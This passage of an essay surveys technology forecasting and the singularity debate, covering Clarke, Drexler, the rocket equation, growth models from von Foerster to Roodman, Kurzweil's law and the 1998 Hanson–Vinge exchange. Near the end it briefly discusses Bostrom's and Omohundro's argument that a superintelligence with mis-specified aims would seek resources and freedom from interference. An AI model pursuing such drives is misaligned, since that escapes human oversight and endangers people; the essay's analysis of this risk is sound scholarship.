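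We also can't use the lists to work out what share of important inventions people foresaw. Everything on the unexpected list already existed when Clarke wrote, because nobody can name unexpected inventions that are still to come, but only about half of the expected inventions exist even now. The lists don't measure importance either. The steam engine and the telephone, both on the expected list, changed daily life as much as most of the unexpected entries did. The lists are good evidence that many major discoveries surprised almost everyone, but weak evidence that the surprises matter most. Researchers have since produced a better test by scoring real forecasts against what happened.

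Even an expected invention can have unforeseen effects. Kelly recalls Clarke saying that it was easy to imagine the automobile as a carriage without a horse, but hard to imagine the vast car parks and drive-through services that came with it.

### An argument that cuts both ways

People who believe in the singularity can cite this argument as support. If nobody can foresee discoveries even at the present pace, faster invention must shorten the prediction horizon. Suppose useful forecasts of technology now reach about twenty years ahead. Machines that invented a hundred times as fast would produce twenty years' worth of inventions in about ten weeks. Unforeseen inventions would also combine with each other, so forecasters would miss most of the parts as well as the final result.

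This argument does not require minds beyond human understanding, which is an advantage because the comparison with a goldfish was the weakest part of Vinge's case. Popper's proof applies to machines too, so even the inventors could not predict what they would find. Clarke similarly wrote in Caltech's magazine that inventions soon to come could affect society more than any prophet could imagine.

A sceptic can use the same premise to question whether superintelligence will be the decisive invention. Superintelligence is itself a picture of the future, which people formed by imagining much more of an ability they already admire. The idea of artificial minds is as old as the Greek myth of the bronze giant Talos, so by Clarke's criterion they belong with the expected inventions. That group includes flying machines, which were built, and telepathy, which was not achieved. Someone in 1900 who tried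 to name the decisive invention of the coming century might well have chosen the airship, but certainly not the transistor. If the next century holds as many surprises as the last, the invention that shapes it most will probably be one that nobody has a word for yet. It might arrive before superintelligence, or make superintelligence matter much less than people expect.

Believers can reasonably reply that "machines will invent better than people do" describes an ability without saying how the machines would work, so Popper and MacIntyre have not shown that it is unpredictable. They can add that such machines would produce later surprises rather than being just one more surprise. But the claim that superintelligence will be *the* decisive invention is much stronger. To justify it, someone would have to compare superintelligence with every rival, including those that nobody has thought of,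 and nobody can do that.

The argument also makes it hard to dismiss other people's forecasts while keeping one's own. Vinge would have needed some source of knowledge about the future other than imagination to justify his forecasts about superhuman minds.

### Drexler's exploratory engineering

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought that physics was such a source. He accepted that nobody can predict what scientists will discover, but argued that people can often calculate what engineers will be able to build. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) applied this idea to machines made of precisely placed atoms, working from physics and broad principles rather than from the technology and trends of the time. He named the method exploratory engineering, according to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*. His essay "Exploring Future Technologies" (1988) gives a general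 account of the method, which is to work out from known physical law what future machines could do, without predicting who will build them or when.

An exploratory engineer analyses a machine that nobody can yet make, using only laws that physicists have tested thoroughly and assuming an unfavourable value for any uncertain quantity. If the design still works on paper, it sets a lower bound on what future technology can do. Later discoveries may allow something far better, but they can't rule out the original design unless the calculation contained a mistake.

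Ordinary engineers can seldom work like this, because their designs have to be affordable, possible to make with existing tools and better than a competitor's. Drexler could ignore all three requirements and accept poor performance in exchange for certainty. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he analysed a computer that calculates with sliding rods of molecular size, and estimated it could execute about 10^16 instructions a second per watt. He expected electronic designs to be faster, but chose rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate.

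This method uses only present knowledge, so Popper's argument doesn't apply to it. Rescher's point that new science can overturn the whole framework of the old also does little to weaken the method, because a new theory still has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it.

It is hard to know whether the calculation has left anything out, because the lower bound depends on every step in the design holding up, and the design in *Nanosystems* has many steps. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's tiny manipulators would be too bulky for the work and that atoms would stick to them. A National Academies committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed and error rates such systems would reach. Drexler rejected Smalley's objections, but by 2026 nobody had built the kind of factory Drexler described.

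### The rocket equation

A calculation with one main step worked much better. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an analysis of how a rocket could travel into space. A rocket of mass m gains speed by throwing exhaust backwards. If it expels a small amount of mass at exhaust speed u, then m dv = −u dm, where dv is the gain in speed and dm the (negative) change in the rocket's mass. Adding up these small gains over the whole flight gives

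Δv = u ln(M/m),

where Δv is the total gain in speed, M the mass at launch and m the mass left when the fuel has run out. The ratio M/m is therefore e^(Δv/u).

People could already calculate from Newton's laws that a satellite must travel at nearly 8 km/s to stay in a low orbit. Gravity and air resistance on the way up raise the total to about 9.4 km/s. Hydrogen burning with oxygen, the combination Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s in a good engine. Dividing 9.4 by 4.4 gives 2.14, and e^2.14 is about 8.5. A rocket weighing 100 tonnes at launch could therefore put about 12 tonnes into orbit, including its own engines and empty tanks.

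| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio to reach orbit | Share of launch mass that reaches orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s, a little better than gunpowder | 12,000 | 0.008% |
| 2 km/s | 110 | 0.9% |
| 3 km/s, roughly kerosene and oxygen | 23 | 4% |
| 4.4 km/s, hydrogen and oxygen | 8.5 | 12% |

Half a century before Sputnik, anyone with this equation could have seen that liquid fuels might reach orbit and gunpowder could not. Tsiolkovsky assumed an exhaust speed of about 5.7 km/s, which is more than real engines achieve and would have made the ratio only about 5. Drexler wanted wide margins because of errors like this. Even with the error, Tsiolkovsky was right that chemical fuels could reach orbit. Relativity doesn't change that conclusion either, since at these speeds it alters the result by about one part in a billion.

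The equation also refutes Bickerton's argument. On his own figures, nitroglycerine could give an exhaust speed of at most about 3.5 km/s, while escaping the Earth takes about 11.3 km/s, so the mass ratio would be about 24 before any losses to gravity and air. Such a rocket would be hard to build but physically possible.

The lower bound did not determine the design of the actual rocket. The one that launched Sputnik in 1957 burned kerosene instead of hydrogen, and dropped some of its engines and tanks on the way up to shed weight. The equation also didn't show how useful a rocket would be. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, correctly calculated that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel, and let his listeners in the House of Lords conclude that it would be useless with so small a payload. As Clarke observes, that conclusion stopped being true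 within months, when the atomic bomb made a small payload worth delivering.

The same gap appears in the peaceful uses of orbit. A 1960s essay in American Heritage forecast that three satellites could link any two points on the globe, with room for billions of telephone channels, though it warned that nobody could foresee the full effects. Communications satellites did spread, but most traffic between continents now travels through glass cables on the seabed as light from lasers, which are on Clarke's list of the unexpected.

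Satellite navigation was even harder to foresee from the equation. The need was old, as the longitude prize shows, and the basic idea had appeared in Edward Everett Hale's story "The Brick Moon" (1869), whose characters set out to launch a brick sphere into orbit so that sailors can find their longitude by looking at it. The practical method was discovered by accident, through Sputnik. Two American physicists listening to its radio signal found that they could work out its orbit from changes in the signal's frequency. In 1958 a colleague realised that someone who already knew the orbit could use the same changes to find their position on the ground.

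The Global Positioning System, which the United States completed in the 1990s, also depends on transistors, atomic clocks and relativity, all three on Clarke's unexpected list. Relativity makes the satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and without a correction the positions the system gives would drift by about eleven kilometres a day. In 1903, when physicists had none of the three, Tsiolkovsky could calculate the fuel needed to reach orbit, but he had no way to foresee that farmers would use satellites to steer tractors or that banks would use them to record the exact time of a trade.

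## 1960 to 2020: what the historical comparisons show

Malthus roughly estimated how much farming would improve without foreseeing any of the inventions that improved it. Since 1960, several researchers have tried something similar for the whole of human history by fitting curves to world population or economic output and extending them into the future. Until about 1800, better technology mostly fed more people rather than making them richer, so population is a rough record of invention up to then, and output is a rough record for the two centuries since.

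### A population curve that ends in 2026

The 1960 population formula that Thorstad recalls came from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who published it in *Science* that November. They collected 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that came closest to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth, and the typical error was only about 7%. The date works out as Friday 13 November 2026, which is also von Foerster's 115th birthday. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of day as a joke.

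Crowded animals compete for food, so their population growth slows as their numbers rise. Von Foerster thought that a larger human population might instead be better at surviving, because people can talk to each other and cooperate. He calculated that Charlemagne could have used his formula to forecast the final date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But if the formula is run backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

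| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the forecast seemed too cautious. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby wrote in *Science* in 1987 that world population was "still ahead of schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, about halfway to the final date. But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman points out, and it halved over the next fifty years. From the mid-1970s the growth rate was below the one the formula required. The population stayed above the curve for another twenty years only because it was already ahead, so anyone who compared totals rather than growth rates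 would have noticed the failure about twenty years late.

Growth slowed mainly because families became smaller, the same change that had proved Malthus wrong. The United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, the same year as the formula, but the pill is only part of the explanation because French families had begun having fewer children in the eighteenth century.

A good fit doesn't settle the date either. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, points out that a final date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also matches the population figures reasonably well.

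### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Kremer (1993) derived the hyperbola from two assumptions. One, from Malthus, is that when an invention raises output per person above subsistence, the population grows until output per person falls back to that level. Output is Ap^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Output per person is then Ap^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. Each level of technology therefore supports a particular number of people, and population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

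The other assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so technology grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Together the assumptions give

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α),

so the growth rate of population is proportional to population.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The match is much weaker in the middle of the record. By his figures, the population grew by about 0.12% a year between 1000 BC and AD 1, rising from 50 million to 170 million. Over the next 1,600 years it was always larger but grew by only 0.07% a year. He attributes several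 of the slow periods to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. That is reasonable, but it leaves most of the support for a smooth acceleration coming from the two ends of the record: prehistory, when the population barely grew, and the modern period, when it grew rapidly.

He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut several inhabited regions off from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

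| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.9 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

In 1500 technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs, and Tasmania had neither boomerangs nor stone tools with handles. Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On the even smaller Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

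Kremer calculates that four regions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24. But the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate, and either difference might have produced the same order. The losses in Tasmania and on Flinders Island are better evidence for a narrower claim, that very small isolated groups struggle to keep the technology they have.

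His model needs both assumptions to produce acceleration, and the Malthusian one stopped holding in the twentieth century. Richer societies have more ideas, but their extra output no longer leads to more people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses this change to explain why growth accelerated for ten thousand years, while output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. If machines could do research, more output could again pay for more researchers, who would produce more ideas and raise output further. The historical record shows that such a feedback loop can accelerate growth, but not whether machines will restore it.

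### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Hanson (1998, revised 2000), describes history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. Hanson used estimates of world output by the economic historian DeLong (1998), but replaced the oldest ones with newer estimates that reach back two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy | Growth of output so far |
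|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 590-fold |

If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The higher the value of a, the more sudden the change between modes. In the best fit, the change to farming is fairly sharp, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry is very gradual.

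Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson supposed that the next mode of growth would be faster by a similar factor, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times as large after a year, so it would very soon reach physical limits. The date of the next transition is less certain than the speed of growth after it. Some of his assumptions put it in the 1970s or 1990s, when it did not happen, and others put it between 2067 and 2120.

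Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his curve should fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three. His forecast depends on two changes of mode, or three if one counts an earlier period in which animal brains grew, which is very little evidence for a rule about the next change. The abstract of a later version of the paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" his conclusion.

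Growth has also been slower than the model predicted since he fitted it. When the old and new modes are equal in size, total growth in the formula is the average of their growth rates, which are about 0.1% and 11% a year. The world economy should therefore have grown by more than 5% a year around 2020. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year, and has grown more slowly since.

*A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes the paper as the main attempt to explore whether another growth mode could follow industry. The idea of modes suits people who think unimagined inventions decide the future, because no farmer in 3000 BC could have described a factory. Hanson observes that a forecast of either earlier jump would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. But countless forecasts that failed also sounded fantastic.

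### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to the hyperbola and added chance. His series begins in 10,000 BC with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion (all in dollars of 1990). In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + a random shock,

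where y is world output, s is the strength of the feedback from output to growth, and δ allows for steady losses or gains. Apart from the shocks, growth is exponential if B is zero and roughly hyperbolic if B is positive. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, whose effects can persist for centuries.

The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the main part of the growth rate rises by almost half each time output doubles. In simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way. The chance of avoiding infinity in the model is about one in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make infinity merely possible.

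He regards this as a fault in the model rather than a forecast, and tested how well the model would have predicted each period from earlier data alone. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations that started in 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. All the figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. Truly random shocks should not keep output above the model's curve for a whole century and then below it for several decades.

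According to *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses DeLong's estimates, successive doublings of world output since antiquity took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

Newer data have also pushed back the median date from Roodman's preferred series, from 2031 using data up to 2000 to 2047 using data up to 2019. Vinge had wanted to avoid this kind of receding date. Along the simple curve that Roodman drew to 2047, output would rise by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026. It has risen by less than a quarter, even allowing for the recovery after the pandemic.

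Roodman's best argument for taking the hyperbola seriously is that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard economic models, economies use output to produce more machines, people and research, which all raise output further. Such a model almost never settles into constant growth unless the economist builds a constant rate into it. Yet income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth there fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. Roodman therefore can't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary pause in a longer acceleration. He also can't rule out a collapse, because when he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, one simulated economy took off and then fell to zero.

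These studies do not independently confirm one another, because all the long series rely heavily on the population estimates of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes the pair as writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." DeLong also estimated early incomes from population growth, so the early part of Hanson's output data is largely derived from population data. In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman conceded that the data may be too bad for sophisticated mathematics to reveal more than ordinary argument.

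### Kurzweil's twenty thousand years

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest claim of this kind, which he called the "law of accelerating returns." He set it out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), restated it in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and used it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to date the singularity to 2045. In the essay, he argues that each stage of evolution or technology provides the tools for the next, so the process speeds up. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but he says inventors then find another that continues the trend.

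Ray Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computers. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that the computing speed available for $1,000 doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend continued across five kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so it did not depend on any one of them.

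Kurzweil then claims that the overall rate of progress across all technology doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The total depends on how the rate rises within each decade. If each decade runs at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800.

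| Each decade counted at | Twentieth century | Twenty-first century | Time for the first 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its opening rate | 10 years | 10,230 years | 34 years |
| A smoothly rising rate | 14 years | 14,800 years | 30 years |
| Its closing rate | 20 years | 20,460 years | 25 years |

Kurzweil says that a century of progress will take only 25 years, and in *Reinventing humanity* he gives the twentieth century a value of twenty years. Both figures match the last row. His count is about 40% too high for a smoothly rising rate, though he could reply that the doubling itself is speeding up, which would raise the total. Either way, an error of this size hardly matters if the rate doubles every decade.

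That premise is much harder to believe. On the smooth count, the first 26 years of this century should have brought 73 years of progress, five times as much as the whole twentieth century. The twentieth century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power, television, computers and, for most people in rich countries, the first electric light at home. Smartphones, cheap gene sequencing and modern AI are major achievements, but few people would say they amount to five times as much progress. One could defend the claim by measuring progress in computations per second, but it would then no longer be about technology in general, let alone how strange life has become.

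Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, although he accepts that growth rates remain finite. An exponential curve has no such phase, because the "knee" where it seems to shoot upwards depends on the graph's scale. A reader in 1950 or 2100 could draw the same curve with the knee in their own time. A hyperbola, by contrast, goes to infinity at a specific date. Kurzweil's law therefore supports at most the claim that change will be fast, and his singular moment needs a separate argument, such as that machines will overtake people in intelligence.

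### Milestones and memory

Kurzweil's other evidence was a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose milestones Kurzweil drew on, rejected the conclusion and argued that the same events fit an S-curve, along which change reaches its fastest pace and then slows.

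Modis and other critics have also objected that compilers choose recent events more densely than old ones. People remember the last few decades in detail and compress a distant millennium into "the spread of farming". If a historian in any year lists three events from the past ten years, three from the ninety years before that and three from the nine hundred before those, the gaps will shrink towards the historian's own time, whether that is AD 900 or 2005. For this reason, Kevin Kelly has said that the singularity is always near on such a chart. Henry Adams felt in 1904 that history was racing, though by Kurzweil's reckoning the rate of progress then was less than a seven-hundredth of its value in 2000.

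Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They show the same pattern, which is a good answer to the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself. The objection about memory still stands, because all fifteen compilers looked back from nearly the same point in history.

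Some of the acceleration would remain after any correction for bias. A thousand years of making stone tools brought less change than the nineteenth century. But the chart cannot show whether change was faster in 2000 than in 1950, because the bias is strongest and the gaps are shortest in that period.

### Travellers from unequal centuries

In 2015, the writer Tim Urban introduced many readers to Kurzweil's idea with a thought experiment on his blog *Wait But Why*. Someone brings a man from 1750 to the present, where cars, phones and space stations amaze him so much that he might die of shock. The man then tries to do the same to a person from 1500, who finds 1750 surprising but survives. To cause a fatal shock, he has to fetch someone from about 12,000 BC, before farming. That person would have to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone who would die of shock in 12,000 BC. The time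 needed for enough progress to cause a fatal shock has therefore shrunk from over 100,000 years to about 14,000, and then to under 300.

Urban's unit has the advantage of measuring change by its effect on people. But nobody has ever measured such a shock, and he chose the dates himself. His example also doesn't show that acceleration continued after the industrial revolution, because his last interval, from 1750 to the present, includes the whole industrial revolution.

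The story does show that a century is a poor unit of progress, and output figures give a rough idea of how unequal the centuries since AD 1 have been. Roodman's series, which follows the long-run estimates of the economist Angus Maddison, gives an income of $467 per person in AD 1. With 170 million people, world output was then about $79 billion. It reached $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. The share of the growth that came after 1820 is therefore

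(73.6 − 0.741)/(73.6 − 0.079) = 99%.

The early figures are shaky, but if output in 1820 had been twice as high as this, the share would still be 98%.

However, counting in dollars understates growth in the early centuries, because a doubling from a low level adds few dollars. Output doubled 3.2 times between AD 1 and 1820 and 6.6 times afterwards, so about a third of the doublings came before 1820. The choice of measure also changes how many years it would take, at today's rate, to make the progress made since Roman times. The table uses average growth from 2000 to 2019 as today's rate.

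| Measure | Share of growth since AD 1 that came after 1820 | Whole gulf in years at today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output in dollars | 99% | 27 |
| Doublings of output | 67% | 190 |
| Doublings of output per person | about 86% | about 120 |

Machines that made the economy grow ten times as fast could thus open a second gap of the same size in under three years, in twelve or in nineteen, depending on the measure. A gap this small is easier for machines to match, but it also makes the comparison with antiquity less impressive. A Roman who woke up in 1750 would still find horses, candles, sailing ships and doctors who bled their patients, so most of the differences between his world and ours arose in the last ten generations.

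Output is also an imperfect measure of invention. It grows when people work more or build more of the same machines, and statisticians struggle to value new goods. DeLong tried to correct for new and better goods by adding a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000. Roodman left this out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

### Signs of slowing

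In a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann compared his grandmother's lifetime with his own and judged that she had lived through the greater technological change. Her generation saw electric light, cars, aeroplanes and radio become ordinary. His generation was born into a world that already had them, and its largest additions were the computer and the internet.

Nordmann's judgement is as subjective as Kurzweil's list of milestones. But he reached it even though the usual bias towards recent events should have led him to favour his own lifetime. He was writing fourteen years before ChatGPT, so someone born in 2000 may one day disagree.

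The economist Robert Gordon supported a similar view with figures in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He used total factor productivity, the part of output that extra hours of work and equipment do not explain, which economists often treat as a measure of innovation. In the United States it grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03% in the next decade, as firms adopted computers and the internet, then fell to 0.40% between 2004 and 2014. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil's law requires, it would have risen about sixteenfold between the 1970s and the 2010s.

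Defenders of the law can point out that these statistics leave out free services such as search engines and online maps, but the earlier figures also left out much of the value of clean water and antibiotics. The missing benefits could explain away the slowdown only if they had grown a great deal since 1970, and by more than the benefits missing from the earlier figures did.

Gordon thinks the slowdown happened because some improvements can occur only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet airliner between about 1830 and 1958, and airliners have not become faster since. Running water and indoor toilets have already freed households from carrying water and waste. He expected American output per hour to grow by only about 1.2% a year until 2040. It has grown faster than that since 2019, though still more slowly than between 1920 and 1970.

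His evidence is strong against the claim that invention has been accelerating everywhere up to now. It is weaker as a forecast, because he cannot list the great inventions still to come. A careful economist in 1870 could have made the same argument about canals, railways and the telegraph, each of which could transform a country only once, and would have failed to foresee nearly everything that Nordmann's grandmother saw.

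## 1998 to 2016: can anything be predicted beyond superintelligence?

A growth curve can at best show how fast the world will change, not what it will be like afterwards. Vinge had concluded in 1993 that nobody could know what the world would be like once superhuman minds existed. In 1998 Robin Hanson, the economist behind the theory of growth modes, invited 34 people to comment on that conclusion, and thirteen did. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it. Vinge replied to each commenter, and the argument then continued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

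Most people Vinge had previously talked to doubted that machines could ever match human minds, but the commentators mostly accepted that machines could. Vinge noted in his reply that they objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Bostrom's reason to steer

Bostrom's comment separated three claims that people make under the name "singularity": Verticality (very fast change), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He thought the first two could come true without the third. Unpredictability means that people cannot find out what the world would be like after superintelligence, which is a stronger claim than the one everyone accepts, that they know little about it. Bostrom pointed out that anyone who believed in Unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nothing they did now would have a foreseeable effect on what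 followed.

This shows that nobody can consistently call the future unknowable and also give advice about how to reach it. It doesn't prove that the future is knowable, because people may simply be helpless. Vinge (2005) gave advice about reaching the future in his slides for a conference, where he favoured research on intelligence amplification because it might let researchers keep up with events as a runaway approached. He was assuming that a slow transition with people still involved would probably end better than a sudden one, which is a forecast about the world beyond the singularity.

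Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economics would predict some of their behaviour. He also proposed a "track hypothesis", according to which the builders' values determine the outcome. Under this hypothesis, people will give the first superintelligence its values, and it will have no reason to change the most basic ones, since greater intelligence doesn't by itself produce new aims. Its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit those values. The future therefore contains a fairly small number of possible tracks, one for each value that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each track ends in a world with as much as possible of whatever that value favours.

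Bostrom admitted that someone who knew the value might still know little about the world it led to. If the value were pleasure, it would be hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to imagine how it would feel. Real builders would be harder to predict from, because a company or government has many goals and its members disagree about which matter most.

The hypothesis also assumes that the builders make no serious mistake. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only aim was to turn the universe into park benches, and found it hard to see why anyone would build one. But by 2014, in his book *Superintelligence*, he thought that giving a machine the intended values was so difficult that its makers might well build something like this by accident.

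Even if nobody knows a superintelligence's aims, a more modest forecast can still be made about what it would try to obtain, though not about what it would do with it. A machine that wanted park benches and one that wanted human happiness would both find energy, raw materials and freedom from interference useful. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it.

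The writer Damien Broderick added another set of distinctions to the exchange, taken from Sandberg. "Singularity" can mean a Transcension, in which people turn into something greater and unknowable; a Wall, or prediction horizon; or an Inflexion Point, the moment of fastest change on an S-curve. In this last sense, the future might become easier to predict after the singularity than before it. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea because it ends inquiry, much as some believers do by appealing to the will of God. Vinge acknowledged the idea's appeal, saying he suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need.

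### What goldfish lack

Vinge's comparison with a goldfish depends on placing all creatures on one scale of intelligence, where none can understand those far above it. Hanson replied that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems with a few fixed abilities and general ones that can express almost any claim. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't form abstract ideas at all. Humans gained this general ability when they acquired language, so a greater mind would be a more capable system of the same general kind. Hanson noted that even rather stupid computer programs can take in most things if someone explains them in enough detail.

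Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared the gap between humans and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with little memory and one with a lot. He thought an open-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind did, given enough time and data.

A proof from 2016 shows how much depends on that condition. Three computer scientists asked whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all had the same colour. They used a program to show that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 onwards. The proof filled 200 terabytes, and a person reading 25 characters a second without sleep would need about 250,000 years to finish it. Anyone who remembers Pythagoras's theorem can understand the question and the answer, and specialists understand the method, but nobody has an explanation of why the colouring fails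 at 7,825 that is short enough to hold in the mind.

Hanson also responded to difficulties of this sort, arguing that groups can understand things too complex for any one member. A million readers could get through the proof in three months. Sullivan observed that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and suggested that companies are already superintelligences of a kind. So people could probably learn what a superintelligence was doing and often check that it worked, but might never see why it chose one plan over another. Hanson's argument is strong against the goldfish example but weaker against the proof, because it concerns what people can understand in principle, while a forecaster has limited time.

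The programmer Hal Finney accepted the comparison with lower animals but argued in the email discussion (a selection survives as Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) that insects do predict human behaviour in the terms that matter to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people who want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time. So even if people were like ants to a superintelligence, they might predict the parts of its behaviour that their own picture of the world covers.

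But Finney's examples are all survivors. Dodos had no fear of large animals, which was safe until sailors landed on Mauritius, and they were extinct within about a century. Cockroaches had no instinct to avoid insecticide either. They adapted because many died and the resistant ones bred, and people would not want to rely on adapting that way.

Hanson concluded that only a "fog of possibilities" obscures the future, not a wall. The fog gets thicker with distance, as it always has. If he is right, forecasters should try to find out which of their forecasts reach furthest ahead, whereas a wall would make that effort pointless.

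### What Vinge gave up

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he called a milder one "very credible", that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He had also begun to find a more ordinary picture plausible. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman mind might likewise have a conscious part no deeper than ours, which made decisions using extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge thought this was "fairly imaginable".

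Hanson was mostly satisfied, but he complained that Vinge's singularity had shrunk to the claim that big changes will come with superhuman minds. Few people would dispute that, or deny that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of progress. Hanson thought the radical part of Vinge's view was that all this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman minds, and he could not get Vinge to defend the timing in detail.

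Another participant, Michael Lorrey, doubted that anyone would ever reach a singularity. He argued that it is a horizon that moves back as people approach, because technology that makes the future stranger also makes people better at imagining it. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see a horizon, but he preferred the word "singularity" because, as he also told Kelly, so large a change might be the end of the person who went through it. The prediction horizon therefore depends on who is predicting, and the strong claim is most plausible for people who stay as they are.

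### Limits that no mind can break

The physicist Michael Nielsen found three separate hypotheses in Vinge's view:

1. Within a few decades, AI will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
2. Once that happens, people will be unable to predict anything further.
3. Technology will make possible everything that the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict it.

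Nielsen thought the first was doubtful because a highly intelligent being need not want to rule. He remarked that Richard Feynman never ran for President. Bacteria and humans could both be called the dominant species on Earth, and they largely need different things.

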